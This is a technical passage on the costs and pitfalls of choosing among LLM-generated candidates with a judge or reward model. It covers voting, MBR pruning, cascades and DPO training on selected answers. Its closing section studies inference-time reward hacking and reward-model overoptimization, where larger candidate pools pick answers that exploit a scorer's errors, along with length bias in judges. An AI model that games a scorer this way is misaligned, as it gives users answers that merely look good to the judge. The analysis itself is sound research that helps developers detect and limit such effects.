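Four solutions took only 6% longer than one, because the GPU had spare capacity. Once the GPU was full, the time rose almost in proportion to the number of solutions. The small model was about 2,000 times as fast as the reasoning judge, partly because it has 1.5 billion parameters instead of 32 billion, but mainly because it doesn't write anything. Models can read a whole text in parallel but must write one token at a time.

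Commercial services show a similar gap. Rao and Callison-Burch ran the classifier Jev, which also writes no text, on nine sets of items for 6.3 cents in 29 seconds. Their three language-model judges cost 29 to 325 times as much and took 30 to 220 times as long, even with more requests running at once on some sets. For another classifier, the provider's rate limit caused most of the wait, so it is worth checking that limit before sending 870 calls at once.

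The price of a judge call also depends on how soon the result is needed. Anthropic halves its prices for batches that it can process later, and this discount can be combined with the one for prefix reuse. OpenAI takes 30% off eligible background requests with a two-hour window and 40% off those with an eight-hour window. These discounts are useful for jobs such as preparing a set of answers overnight, but not when a user is waiting. OpenAI's faster Ultrafast service for GPT-6.2 costs three times the standard rate, rising to six times in March 2027.

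### A judge or a stronger generator

Before paying for selection, a developer should check whether a stronger generator would make it unnecessary. In the example above, one answer from GPT-6.2 Astra costs 1.8 cents. Generating 30 Sol candidates and scoring them pointwise costs as much as 13 Astra answers, and using MBR instead of pointwise scoring costs as much as 210 Astra answers. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists the same prices as OpenAI does for Astra, so the comparison also holds for Fable 5.2. No study appears to have tested whether an answer that a judge selects from 30 Sol candidates is better than one Astra answer.

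With judge MBR, Llama-2-13B slightly outperformed Llama-2-70B in experiments by Wu and colleagues, but the same arithmetic makes this look less impressive. A model does roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. With the token counts used here, the small generator and its judge would need over 200 times as much computation as one answer from the large generator. Judge MBR can still be worthwhile if the larger model doesn't fit on the available hardware, or if the generator is already the strongest one available.

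Judging narrows the gap between weak and strong generators. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to filter 64 answers per problem from Gemma2-9B and from Gemma2-27B, and measured how many of the accepted answers were correct. Filtering reduced the larger model's lead by 75.7%, because weak generators make mistakes that are easier for a judge to catch. But the comparison leaves out the cost of 64 GPT-4o verdicts per problem, which could easily exceed the saving from using the smaller generator.

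### A judge or more candidates

Where answers end in a number or an option letter, extra candidates can vote, so a judge has to be worth more than the votes the same money would buy. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared the two uses of computation directly. If a model writes S solutions and checks each one V times, and a check is λ times as long as a solution, the total cost in units of one solution is

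C = S(1 + λV)

When λ = 2, one check takes as much compute as generating two solutions. Generating eight solutions and checking each four times therefore takes as much compute as generating 8 × (1 + 4 × 2) = 72 solutions, so the fair comparison is with a vote over 72 solutions, not eight.

On the MATH problems, Llama-3.1-8B with 32 checks per solution needed eight times as much computation as voting to match its result, counting the checks, even though it used only a quarter as many solutions. The table gives the extra computation the judge needed to match voting, and to beat voting's best result by the gain shown.

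| Model, as generator and judge | Problems | To match voting | To beat voting | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained to check | MATH | 8 times | 128 times | 3.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, trained to check | MATH | 64 times | 512 times | 5.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | MATH | 4 times | 64 times | 1.7% |
| QwQ-32B, a reasoning model | AIME 2025 | 4 times | 16 times | 2.5% |

Voting did better at small compute budgets but stopped improving at around 128 solutions. Beyond that point, more computation produced more correct answers only with the judge. The judge helped most on hard problems, with a relative gain of up to 30%. Some of the gains in the table are tiny in absolute terms, since the MATH test used only 128 problems and a 1.7% gain is about two problems.

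Singhi and colleagues also estimated how a developer who uses a judge should divide a compute budget, C, between generating solutions and checking them. The best number of solutions grew in proportion to C^0.57, and the best number of checks per solution grew in proportion to C^0.39. With ten times the compute, the developer should therefore generate about 3.7 times as many solutions and run about 2.5 times as many checks on each.

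Montgomery and colleagues found a less compute-intensive way to improve on voting, which was to weight each vote by a small model's score for that solution. With 32 solutions to each AIME 2025 problem, weighted voting was right 68.8% of the time, compared with 66.6% for a plain vote, and the scoring added only 2% to the computation. The scoring model was a poor selector by itself, since picking the highest-scoring solution was right only 60.8% of the time.

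At equal waiting times, their methods of combining votes with scores beat the reasoning judge for any budget under 22.5 minutes, by as much as 15.3 points at 13.8 minutes. That largest gap overstates the judge's disadvantage. According to the timings above, generating and judging a single solution took 13.8 minutes, so the judge probably had nothing to choose from. At 15.7 minutes, enough for four judged solutions, the difference was 2.8 points. Chang and colleagues saw the same pattern in their fixed-budget experiment, where comparisons lost to voting only when the budget was small.

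The scoring model had been trained on mathematics problems with known answers, so a developer can't assume that it would work as well elsewhere.

### When extra candidates stop helping

*Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that extra candidates may add little without a good way to choose among them. On 2,450 medical questions, a single answer was right 39.9% of the time. Voting over five answers used five times as many tokens and reached 41.1%. A committee whose members read and commented on each other's answers used almost 11 times as many tokens and reached 42.2%. Yet the share of questions with at least one correct initial answer was 13 to 14 points higher than the accuracy of these methods. The committee often discarded the correct answer because a wrong one was more popular.

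A judge recovered some of these losses. Combining each answer's frequency with a judge's ranking raised accuracy from 63.8% for voting alone to about 70.9% on 81,390 fixed sets of candidates from five benchmarks. This gain is much larger than the committee's, though it was measured on different questions. A judge can rank a whole set in one call, which is the cheapest procedure in the price table.

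How much a judge helps depends on how often the generator is right. When only a very small share of the generator's answers to a question were correct, the judge ranked wrong answers above correct ones more often than not. The judge's ability to tell them apart was halfway between chance and its best level when about 15% of the answers were correct. On the very hard questions of Humanity's Last Exam, it reached that halfway point at 29% for multiple choice and 37% for open answers. If correct answers are rare, spending money on a stronger generator is therefore likely to achieve more than spending it on judging. A judge helps most when correct answers are common but still outnumbered by wrong ones. When correct answers are in the majority, it is hard to improve on voting.

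### A better judge or a cheaper one

A cheap judge wastes money if it can't tell the candidates apart, because the developer pays for several candidates and gets one little better than a random pick. Landesberg tested cheaper judges against labels from GPT-5.2, not from people. GPT-4.1-nano cost a thirty-fifth as much as GPT-5.2 and had a recovery of only 2%. GPT-5-mini cost a seventh as much as GPT-5.2 and reached 52%.

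Singhi and colleagues found that training a small model to check solutions, rather than only prompting it, let it reach the same accuracy with up to 16 times less computation. *Time to REFLECT* found that judges of research agents usually detected more errors with more expensive settings, but that price alone didn't determine the results.

However, a stronger judge doesn't always justify its extra cost. In the experiments with filtered answers, Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4o had no advantage over the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B when the generator was strong or the problems were very easy or very hard. Neither judge helped much in those cases, so even the cheaper one may not have been worth using.

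## Lowering the cost

With 30 candidates, MBR takes 870 judge calls, many of them to score candidates that are unlikely to win. A developer can skip some of these calls, send them to a cheaper model, or run selection once and train the generator on the results. Researchers developed several of these methods for translation metrics, and one of them can't work with a judge.

| Method | What it saves | Works with a judge? | Evidence with a judge |
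|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping weak candidates early | MBR pairs | Yes | None found |
| Estimating missing scores | MBR pairs | Probably | None found |
| Averaging the references | Nearly all MBR pairs | No, needs vectors or word counts | – |
| Shortlisting with a cheap measure | Expensive calls | Yes | None found |
| Rescoring only the top candidates | Repeated calls | Yes | One simulation |
| Deferring to a stronger judge | Expensive calls | Yes | Several studies, small gains |
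| Training on selected answers | All selection at run time | Yes | One study |

### Scoring fewer pairs

In Cheng and Vlachos (2023), *Faster Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding with Confidence-based Pruning*, the selector drops weak candidates before scoring them against every pseudo-reference. The algorithm works in rounds:

1. Score all the candidates against a small batch of pseudo-references and find the current leader.
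2. Draw a random sample from that batch, of the same size and with repeats allowed, and recalculate the averages. Do this 500 times. It reuses the existing scores, so it needs no new calls.
3. Drop any candidate that matches or beats the leader in no more than 1% of the samples.
4. Double the number of pseudo-references and repeat with the remaining candidates, until only one is left or the pseudo-references run out.

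In this invented example, a judge has scored three candidates against the same eight pseudo-references.

| | Scores | Average | Chance of matching or beating the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 5, 4, 5, 4, 5, 4, 5, 4 | 4.50 | – |
| A | 4, 5, 4, 4, 4, 5, 4, 4 | 4.25 | 26% |
| B | 3, 4, 3, 4, 3, 4, 3, 3 | 3.38 | 0.04% |

B can tie with the leader only if all eight draws fall on the three pseudo-references where their scores were equal, so the algorithm drops B and keeps A for another round.

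For German–English translation with about 256 candidates, pruning cut the number of calls to COMET, a trained metric, from 65,082 to 3,831. It chose the same translation as full MBR for 85% of sentences. Where the two differed, bilingual readers preferred full MBR in 48 cases and the pruned version in 42, with 35 ties. Total running time fell by only about half, because generating and embedding the texts took as long as before.

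The algorithm needs only scores, so it would work unchanged with a judge. However, it would save much less with 30 candidates. If the first round uses eight of the candidates as pseudo-references, it takes 232 calls, so the total can't fall by more than 73%. The rounds also have to run one after another.

Trabelsi and colleagues avoid the rounds by scoring a random selection of pairs and estimating the rest. They put the scores in a table, with a row for each candidate and a column for each pseudo-reference, and assume that most of the table follows a simple pattern. In the simplest version, each score is the product of two numbers, one for how strong the candidate is and one for how high scores against that pseudo-reference tend to be. Suppose candidate A scores 4 against pseudo-reference R and 2 against pseudo-reference S, and candidate B scores 5 against R. The estimate for B against S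 is then 5 × 2/4 = 2.5.

The full method gives each candidate and each reference a short list of numbers, xᵢ and yⱼ, and estimates each pair's score as their dot product, xᵢ · yⱼ. It fits the candidates' numbers to the known scores while holding the references' numbers fixed, then does the reverse, and repeats both steps 10 to 30 times. It then selects the candidate with the highest average in the completed table. The calculation takes about 0.2 seconds on an ordinary processor.

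With 128 candidates, scoring one pair in 16 gave translations as good as those from full MBR according to COMET22, a metric not used in the selection. The table below gives COMET22 scores for English–German translation with 32 candidates, where full MBR takes 1,024 calls and scores 83.52. It also includes two simpler ways of making the same number of calls.

| Method | 64 calls | 128 calls | 256 calls |
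|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the missing scores | 82.94 | 83.47 | 83.57 |
| Full MBR on fewer candidates | 82.55 | 82.91 | 83.23 |
| All candidates, fewer pseudo-references | 80.72 | 82.29 | 82.97 |

An eighth of the calls was enough to come very close to full minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding. For English–German, using fewer candidates was the better of the two simple methods, and it also avoids generating the rest. For German–English, the two methods performed about equally well.

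A small human evaluation was less favourable to the estimated scores. On 65 English–German passages where the methods disagreed, professional translators gave full MBR an average error score of 1.17 and the completed table 1.37 (lower is better). The simple methods did worse, at 1.57 and 1.75.

It is uncertain how well the method would work with a judge. Trabelsi and colleagues show that a single pattern accounts for most of each table, but this is partly because all the scores are fairly high, and a table of identical scores would fit a single pattern perfectly. Selection depends on the small differences that remain. A judge that scores in whole numbers and gives different scores between runs adds random variation to those differences that an algorithm can't predict. A developer could test the method cheaply by computing full tables for a few dozen prompts, hiding most of the scores and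 checking whether the method still selects the same candidate.

### Why a judge can't use an average reference

Averaging the references saves far more than either of these methods. *Linear-time Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding with Reference Aggregation* (Vamvas and Sennrich, 2024) describes a selector that combines all the pseudo-references into one and scores each candidate against it. The number of comparisons then grows linearly with the number of candidates rather than quadratically.

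For a simple embedding utility, this changes nothing but the cost. If the utility is the dot product of two vectors, e(yᵢ) · e(yⱼ), then a candidate's average utility is

(1/N) Σⱼ e(yᵢ) · e(yⱼ) = e(yᵢ) · [(1/N) Σⱼ e(yⱼ)]

The expression in square brackets is the average vector, which the system computes once. Word-overlap measures can use average word or letter counts in a similar way. COMET passes its vectors through another neural network, so averaging them gives only an approximation.

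With 1,024 candidates, the method cut COMET's scoring time from 23.1 seconds per passage to 1.1. Quality, measured by the separate metric BLEURT, fell from 74.93 to 74.67 but stayed above beam search's 73.17.

A judge reads the candidate and the reference together as text, so it has no separate vectors to average, and 30 texts can't be averaged into one. Vamvas and Sennrich point out the same obstacle for BLEURT, which also processes both texts jointly, and leave open whether any form of averaging could work for such models.

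The nearest substitute is to show the judge several pseudo-references in one prompt. With the token counts from the cost example, one call with five references takes 2,900 input tokens and produces one verdict, while five separate calls take 6,500 input tokens and produce five verdicts. But the judge would have to weigh the references itself, and might give too much weight to the first one.

### Shortlisting before judging

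A measure that takes little compute can still save judge calls by narrowing the candidates first. Vamvas and Sennrich used the averaged version of COMET to cut 1,024 candidates to 20, then ran full MBR with ordinary COMET on those. This recovered most of the lost quality, with a score of 74.87, and took 1.5 seconds instead of 23.1.

The shortlist worked well because the same metric, COMET, was used both to make it and to choose from it. With chrF, a measure of character overlap, as the first stage, the ranking matched COMET's much less closely. Rankings from embeddings and from a language model judge probably differ at least as much.

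With 30 candidates, the system can use an embedder to compare each one with the average vector and keep the six closest. The judge then scores each of the six against the other five, which takes 6 × 5 = 30 calls instead of 30 × 29 = 870. The table compares this method with some alternatives, using the prices and token counts from the cost example.

| Procedure | Judge calls | Judging cost |
|---|---|---|
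| MBR over all 30 candidates | 870 | $3.57 |
| Shortlist of 6, each scored against the other 29 candidates | 174 | $0.71 |
| Pointwise scores for all 30, then MBR among the top 6 | 60 | $0.22 |
| Embedding shortlist of 6, then MBR among them | 30 | $0.12 |
| Pointwise scores for all 30 | 30 | $0.10 |

The embedding shortlist cuts the cost of judging by 97%, to slightly less than the $0.13 it costs to generate the candidates. The main risk is that it discards the best answer, because the embedder keeps the candidates most typical of the group, whether or not they are right. If 24 of the 30 candidates give three weeks as the time hard-boiled eggs keep and six give the correct answer of one week, the shortlist of six may contain only three-week answers. The judge then can't return the right answer, and the pseudo-references all support the wrong one. Scoring the shortlist against all 29 other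 candidates would add different references but wouldn't bring back a discarded answer.

The choice of embedder also matters. The answers Wu and colleagues selected with the SFR embedder alone were worse than greedy answers on AlpacaEval, so a shortlist from SFR might be worse than six candidates picked at random.

The embedder's shortlist of six should be compared with six random candidates, which a developer could generate for under three cents. If quality follows a normal distribution, the best of six random candidates is on average 1.27 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.04 for the best of 30. Six random candidates therefore provide 62% of the gain from 30, and the embedder is only useful if its shortlist does better than that.

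To check this, a developer can run full MBR on a sample of prompts and count how often the shortlist includes its winner. One hundred prompts would cost about $360. A low count isn't necessarily a problem, since several candidates may be almost equally good. The quality of the final answers is therefore the better test. When Cheng and Vlachos pruned more aggressively, the share of exact matches with the best available estimate fell from 87% under standard MBR to 74%, but the average COMET score didn't fall.

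Shortlisting with pointwise scores costs ten cents more than using an embedder, but it gives a correct minority answer a chance of making the shortlist. Its weakness is that more than six candidates may tie for the top score.

### Smaller judges and selective rescoring

A smaller judge makes each call cheaper, and averaging several of its scores can partly make up for its weakness. Lail and Markham found that averaging eight ratings instead of using one helped smaller models more. The gain was 9.8 percentage points for GPT-5.4, 14.4 for GPT-5.4 mini and 19.1 for GPT-5.4 nano. With eight ratings, nano reached 71.4%, almost the same as a single rating from GPT-5.4, at 40% of the cost. Part of these gains came from breaking ties.

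Averaging reduces random variation in a judge's ratings but doesn't correct errors caused by missing knowledge. Even with eight ratings each, nano picked the same winner as GPT-5.4 on only about 70% of prompts, and mini on 79%.

A developer can also lower the cost by repeating only the scores that might change the result. Landesberg simulated this on 500 prompts with four candidates each. The judge scores each candidate once on a scale from 0 to 1, and scoring stops if the leader is at least 0.10 ahead. Otherwise, the judge rescores the top two until the gap is that large or each has three scores.

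| Method | Accuracy | Calls per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| One score per candidate | 48.4% | 4.0 |
| Rescore the top two when close | 51.0% | 7.7 |
| Five scores per candidate | 51.4% | 20.0 |

Most of the saving came from ignoring the bottom two candidates. The rule used an average of 7.7 calls per prompt, out of a maximum of eight. It almost never stopped early because the top scores nearly always tied. The rule also leaves out a third candidate that ties with the top two. The gain of 2.6 points amounts to 13 prompts out of 500, so its true size is uncertain.

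### Deferring to a stronger judge

In a *cascade*, a cheap judge handles every prompt first and passes the doubtful ones to a stronger judge. If the cheap judge costs a seventh as much and passes on a quarter of the prompts, the cascade costs 1/7 + 1/4, or about 39%, as much as using the stronger judge for every prompt.

Even deferring a random quarter of prompts to GPT-5.2 would raise GPT-5-mini's recovery from 52% to 0.75 × 52% + 0.25 × 100% = 64%, as measured by GPT-5.2's own labels. A signal for choosing which prompts to defer is therefore useful only if it achieves higher recovery than random deferral at the same cost.

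The obvious signal for deciding which prompts to send to a stronger judge is the margin between the first judge's top two scores. Landesberg tested this signal by using the reference labels as a perfect stronger judge for a quarter of the prompts. The table gives the average quality of the selected answers on a scale from 0 to 1.

| How to choose the prompts | Quality | Share of the possible improvement over random |
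|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.798 | 0% |
| Smallest margin | 0.800 | 5% |
| Widest stated uncertainty | 0.808 | 26% |
| Perfect choice | 0.836 | 100% |

The margin failed mainly because it was zero on 99% of prompts, so it couldn't separate them. But it was a poor signal even in principle. The expected benefit of deferring a prompt is

P(the judge is wrong) × (average loss when it is wrong)

Across all 5,000 prompts, the judge was right slightly more often when the margin was large, but its mistakes also tended to be more serious. The two effects roughly cancelled out.

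The judge gave each score with a range meant to contain the right value 95% of the time. Wider ranges came with slightly more errors and clearly larger losses per error. The fifth of prompts with the widest ranges stood to gain 3.6 times as much from the stronger judge as the fifth with the narrowest. The ranges were too narrow, containing the label only 74% of the time, but their relative widths were still informative. The spread of five repeated scores predicted the benefit of deferring to the stronger judge about as well (both correlations were 0.26), but it takes five times as many calls.

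Stated uncertainty is much cheaper, at about 21 output tokens per score instead of 6, but its correlation with the benefit was only 0.13 on mathematics problems and 0.10 in a follow-up on 300 prompts. Choosing by stated uncertainty improved quality by only 0.010 over random choice, and the gain would probably be smaller with a real stronger judge, which makes mistakes.

Two other studies from 2026 found little benefit from deferring. Lail and Markham used the variation in GPT-5.4 mini's repeated scores to decide how many GPT-5.4 ratings to request for each answer. This reached 74.9% accuracy, measured on only about 340 prompts, at 1.6 times the cost of a single GPT-5.4 rating. Averaging eight ratings from mini alone was more accurate and cheaper, reaching 79.2% at 1.2 times the cost of a single GPT-5.4 rating.

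Part of the problem was that the variation was only weakly related to mistakes. Lail and Markham also tried replacing mini's scores for individual answers with GPT-5.4's, but this rarely changed which of the four answers came first. It also mixes scores from two judges that may not be equally strict. Sending all the candidates for a doubtful prompt to the stronger judge, as in Landesberg's test, avoids mixing scores.

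Rao and Callison-Burch tested cascades in which a classifier, either Jev or a similar model from Perplexity called the Decider, judged each item first and passed the ones it was least confident about to a language-model judge. They chose the confidence threshold on half of the items and measured the results on the other half. In the main test, no cascade that began with Jev beat the best single judge by more than 1.5 percentage points on average, and on six of the nine sets of items these cascades did worse. Even when they chose thresholds with hindsight and used judges with more reasoning, the gain never exceeded 2.7 points with judges in the same price class.

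A cascade can be more accurate than its stronger judge only on items where the cheaper judge is right and the stronger one is wrong. There were few such items because the judges tended to make the same mistakes. The gains with the Decider were small for a different reason. It was already the best single judge on six of the nine sets, so deferring to another judge could improve accuracy only a little.

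On seven of the nine sets, a cascade that began with Jev matched the best language-model judge for less than half the price. It cost 7% as much for chemistry answers but almost the full price for learners' essays, because Jev's confidence there was unrelated to whether it was right. These tests concerned verdicts on individual criteria, and choosing among similar candidates may be harder. A developer should expect a cascade to match the stronger judge's accuracy at a lower price, but not to exceed it, and should first check whether the cheap judge is good enough alone.

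### Training the generator on selected answers

All of these methods still generate and judge several candidates for every question. Wu and colleagues removed that cost by training the generator to produce the kind of answer the judge selects. They began with the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B, which they first trained on 3,000 example conversations so that the models could follow instructions. They then ran three rounds of the following procedure:

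1. Take 3,000 new prompts and generate 12 candidates for each.
2. Score the candidates by MBR with Prometheus-2-7B.
3. Pair the highest-scoring candidate for each prompt with the lowest-scoring one.
4. Train the model on these pairs and use the result as the generator in the next round.

The training method was *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which minimises

−log σ(β [log π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)])

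Here y⁺ is the better answer to prompt x and y⁻ is the worse one. The model in training is π, π₀ is a frozen copy of it from before the round, σ is the logistic function, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to the difference. The loss falls as the model raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, compared with the frozen copy.

The table gives the win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

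| Model and method | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, greedy | 5.18% | 8.24% |
| Starting model, MBR with 30 candidates | 9.99% | 13.6% |
| After one round, greedy | 5.68% | 10.8% |
| After two rounds, greedy | 7.22% | 13.9% |
| After three rounds, greedy | 8.86% | 15.3% |
| Three rounds with best-of-N scores, greedy | 6.40% | 12.8% |

After three rounds of training, a single greedy answer from the 13B model beat MBR over 30 answers from the starting model. The 7B model achieved most of the MBR gain. On the first turn of MT-Bench, both trained models scored higher than their starting versions did with MBR, but the benchmark doesn't correct for length and the trained models wrote longer answers.

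Including the bad examples in training mattered. When Wu and colleagues trained the 7B model only to imitate the highest-scoring answers, it reached just 6.48% after three rounds. Training on 12,000 ordinary example conversations did about as well, at 6.35%.

The one-time cost is modest compared with the cost of selection at run time. Three rounds require 3 × 3,000 × 12 = 108,000 answers and 3 × 3,000 × 132 = 1,188,000 judge calls. MBR with 30 candidates reaches that number of judge calls after fewer than 1,400 questions. At the prices in the cost example, the calls would cost about $4,900, not including training. The developer also needs access to the generator's weights, or a provider that offers this kind of training.

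These results may not carry over to current models. The starting models were weak because they had seen little training data, and even the trained 13B model scored less than the 19.0% that Meta's chat version of Llama-2-13B achieved with greedy decoding. A current chat model has already had extensive preference training, so it probably has less to gain. The improvement was also smaller for mathematics and coding than for writing, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the large share of writing tasks among the training prompts.

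A later experiment used a much stronger model for a narrower task. In *Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Error Span Detection*, Lyu, Song and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.3-70B mark the errors in translations, and trained it on the best and worst of 256 attempts. Greedy decoding then scored 0.938 on their measure of overlap with human markings, compared with 0.932 for MBR and 0.922 for greedy decoding before training. The same measure had chosen the training examples, which favours the trained model, but the results also held on a separate test of how well the markings ranked translation systems. The utility was a formula rather than a judge, so the experiment supports the training method but doesn't show that a judge's choices are safe to train on.

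The main risk is that training builds the judge's errors into the generator. If the judge tends to prefer long or confident answers, each round trains the model to write them, and the judge then chooses among candidates that are already longer or more confident. A developer who uses the judge only for selection at run time can replace it the same day they discover such a bias, but after training, the bias affects every answer until someone retrains the model or restores an earlier version. Wu and colleagues measured most of the improvement with GPT-4o, which may share some of Prometheus's preferences. A developer should therefore keep the original weights and, after every round, have people compare the trained model's answers with the original's.

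## How selection by a judge goes wrong

A judge's mistakes harm selection more than its average accuracy suggests. A candidate can win because it is good or because the judge overrates it, and a larger set of candidates is more likely to include one that the judge badly overrates. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the *winner's curse* in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value and pays too much.

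Suppose a judge's score is a candidate's true quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. With 30 candidates, the highest-scoring candidate's score is on average 2.89 above the mean. Half of that gap is quality and half is error, so the judge overrates this candidate by about 1.44, even though its errors average zero over all the candidates. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) shows that, in general, the gap splits between quality and error in proportion to their variances.

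These errors reduce the gain from selection, but the winner's quality still rises with N. Other errors can stop or reverse this rise.

### The ceiling for a yes-or-no judge

Suppose 20% of a generator's answers are right, and a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the judge accepts 18 right ones and 8 wrong ones, so 18 / 26 = 69% of accepted answers are right. The system returns a random accepted candidate, or a random candidate if the judge accepts none. As the number of candidates grows, the system's accuracy approaches 69% but never exceeds it.

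| Candidates | At least one is right | Accuracy | Accuracy if the judge accepts only 5% of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 4 | 59% | 49% | 52% |
| 16 | 97% | 69% | 80% |
| 64 | 100% | 69% | 82% |

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives a general formula. If a is the probability that a sample is both right and accepted, and s is the probability that it is accepted, the chance of returning a right accepted answer is

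(a/s) · (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The ceiling is a/s. Iyengar counts a prompt as a failure if the judge accepts no candidate. Counting that way would lower the accuracy in the example to 18% for one candidate and 48% for four.

Wrongly accepted answers matter most when N is large. Halving them would raise the ceiling from 69% to 82%, while accepting every right answer would raise it only to 71%. The ceiling is also lower on hard problems, falling to 32% for the same judge if only 5% of answers are right.

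More verdicts per candidate don't always help. Iyengar used stored verdicts from eight judges on answers by Llama-3.1-70B, and compared a single verdict from a random judge with the majority of nine verdicts. On the MATH-500 problems, the majority accepted slightly more of the right answers (95.5% instead of 93.1%) but also more of the wrong ones (53.4% instead of 50.7%), and accuracy barely changed. A third of the wrong answers had been accepted by at least six of the eight judges. On the GPQA science questions, the majority accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers, and accuracy with 64 candidates rose by 4.8 percentage points.

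Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, describe the same ceiling for unit tests, which accept or reject programs. They counted a correct program as a gain and a wrong program that passed the tests as a loss. When the loss was four times the gain, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models, even if computation was free. Models solve easy tasks within a few attempts, so later attempts go mostly to hard tasks, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong.

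Changing the generator can also change the judge's error rate. Stroebl and colleagues found that passing programs were more often wrong when a weak model had written them. But Iyengar found that 31% of GPT-4o's wrong programs passed, compared with 1.5% of those from Vicuna-7B, a weak model. The two findings are compatible because a strong model makes fewer mistakes, but its mistakes are harder to catch.

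At a fixed passing score, 16 of 19 reward models showed a similar pattern, passing wrong answers from Llama-3.1-70B more often than those from Llama-3.1-8B. The difference disappeared when Iyengar reset the passing score for each generator so that 90% of its right answers passed.

### When more candidates lower quality

Gao and colleagues measured how far selection moves the output away from what the generator normally writes. For best-of-N, the distance is

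D = log N − (N − 1)/N

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, calculated with natural logarithms. If there are no ties, it depends only on N, whatever the scorer. It is 0 for one candidate, 2.4 for 30, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10.0 for 60,000.

Human labels for so many candidates would have been very expensive, so Gao and colleagues let a large reward model play the part of the humans. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences and used them to select answers. As N grew, the large model's score for the selected answers first rose and then fell. With d as the square root of D, the curve was close to

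quality = d(α − βd)

where α and β are constants for each scorer. In an invented case with α = 1 and β = 0.25, quality is 0.95 with 30 candidates, peaks at 1.00 with about 150, returns to 0.95 with 1,000 and falls to 0.66 with 60,000. The decline is slow because D grows with the logarithm of N.

Scorers did better when they were larger or had more training data. A larger generator gained less from selection, but its quality peaked at almost the same distance. These experiments used models from the GPT-3 era, and no people judged the results.

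Khalaf and colleagues later proved that, under fairly broad conditions, true quality either moves in one direction as the number of candidates, N, grows or has exactly one turning point. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proved that, in the worst case, the loss from best-of-N grows in proportion to √N times the scorer's error, so quadrupling the number of candidates can double the loss.

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had Llama-3.2-3B write up to 512 answers per problem and used a reward model to choose among them. When they checked the chosen answers against the correct solutions, they found that accuracy declined with large samples. They attribute the decline to answers unlike those the reward model learned from. A large sample contains more of these answers, and the reward model gives some of them undeserved high scores.

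Their remedy is to subtract a penalty for unusual answers. They train a small network on typical answers to predict the reward model's internal features. The network predicts poorly when an answer is unusual, so they use its error as the penalty. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Selection by | GSM8K, best N | GSM8K, N = 512 | MATH-500, best N | MATH-500, N = 512 | BIG-Bench Hard, best N | BIG-Bench Hard, N = 512 |
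|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Reward model minus penalty | 82.6 | 81.1 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |
| Smallest penalty only | 81.3 | 80.3 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 22.9 | 22.1 |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K, the benchmark the network had trained on. On the other two, ignoring the reward model and picking the most typical answer worked best. The method also needs access to the scorer's internal features, which a developer who rents a judge from a provider doesn't have.

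A simpler remedy is to use fewer candidates. Khalaf and colleagues' algorithm, HedgeTune, finds the best number of candidates, N, from a set of answers that have both the scorer's scores and true quality scores. In their experiments, it found the N at which true quality peaked. A developer with true quality scores can also compare the selected answers at several values of N. Another option is to pick an answer at random, giving higher-scored answers a higher probability, which relies less on the top score.

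Gao and Yu and their colleagues measured declines with reward models that give continuous scores. For a judge that gives only a few whole-number scores, Iyengar's formulas imply that accuracy approaches the share of top-scoring answers that are right. Suppose 80% of the answers that get a 4 are right but only 60% of those that get a 5, because the judge reserves 5 for elaborate answers. Accuracy then falls towards 60% as N grows, since almost every prompt eventually has a candidate with a 5.

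### Preference for longer answers

A judge may prefer longer answers because they are more complete or because it favours length itself. *Judging the Judges* (2026) separates these explanations by asking judges to compare complete answers with padded and shortened versions. Four judges, labelled Pro, Llama, Flash and Claude, preferred the complete answer to the shortened one 88% to 100% of the time. On a scale where 0 means no preference, the first three also favoured padding, at +0.40, +0.44 and +0.24, while Claude slightly disfavoured it, at −0.12.

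Some scorers prefer short answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on GSM8K solutions, some of them rewritten to be at least two or three times as long. One model, AllenAI-Llama-8B, chose the correct solution 81.2% of the time when it was concise and 56.2% when it was verbose. A correction for length raised the rate for verbose solutions to 75.5% without lowering the rate for concise ones.

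The same correction showed that DeBERTa was a much weaker scorer. Before the correction, it was right 83.7% of the time when the correct solution was verbose, but only 49.5% when it was concise. Afterward, both figures were about 46%, slightly worse than guessing, so its apparent skill came from relying on length.

The bias makes winners differ in length from the average candidate. If scores and lengths have a correlation of 0.3 among candidates for the same prompt, the winner of 30 candidates is about 0.3 × 2.04 = 0.61 standard deviations longer than average, or 49 tokens if the standard deviation is 80 tokens.

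Picking longer answers doesn't prove that a judge is biased, since longer answers may contain more useful information. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) uses a better test, which takes the judge's accuracy when the better answer is longer minus its accuracy when the better answer is shorter. A judge that is right 85% of the time when the better answer is longer and 65% of the time when it is shorter has a length bias of 20 points.

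A developer can correct length bias by using labelled candidates to estimate how much the judge's score rises with length at equal quality, then subtracting that amount. The length-controlled win rate in AlpacaEval 2.0 makes a similar correction for whole systems. A blanket penalty on length would also mark down answers that need to be long.

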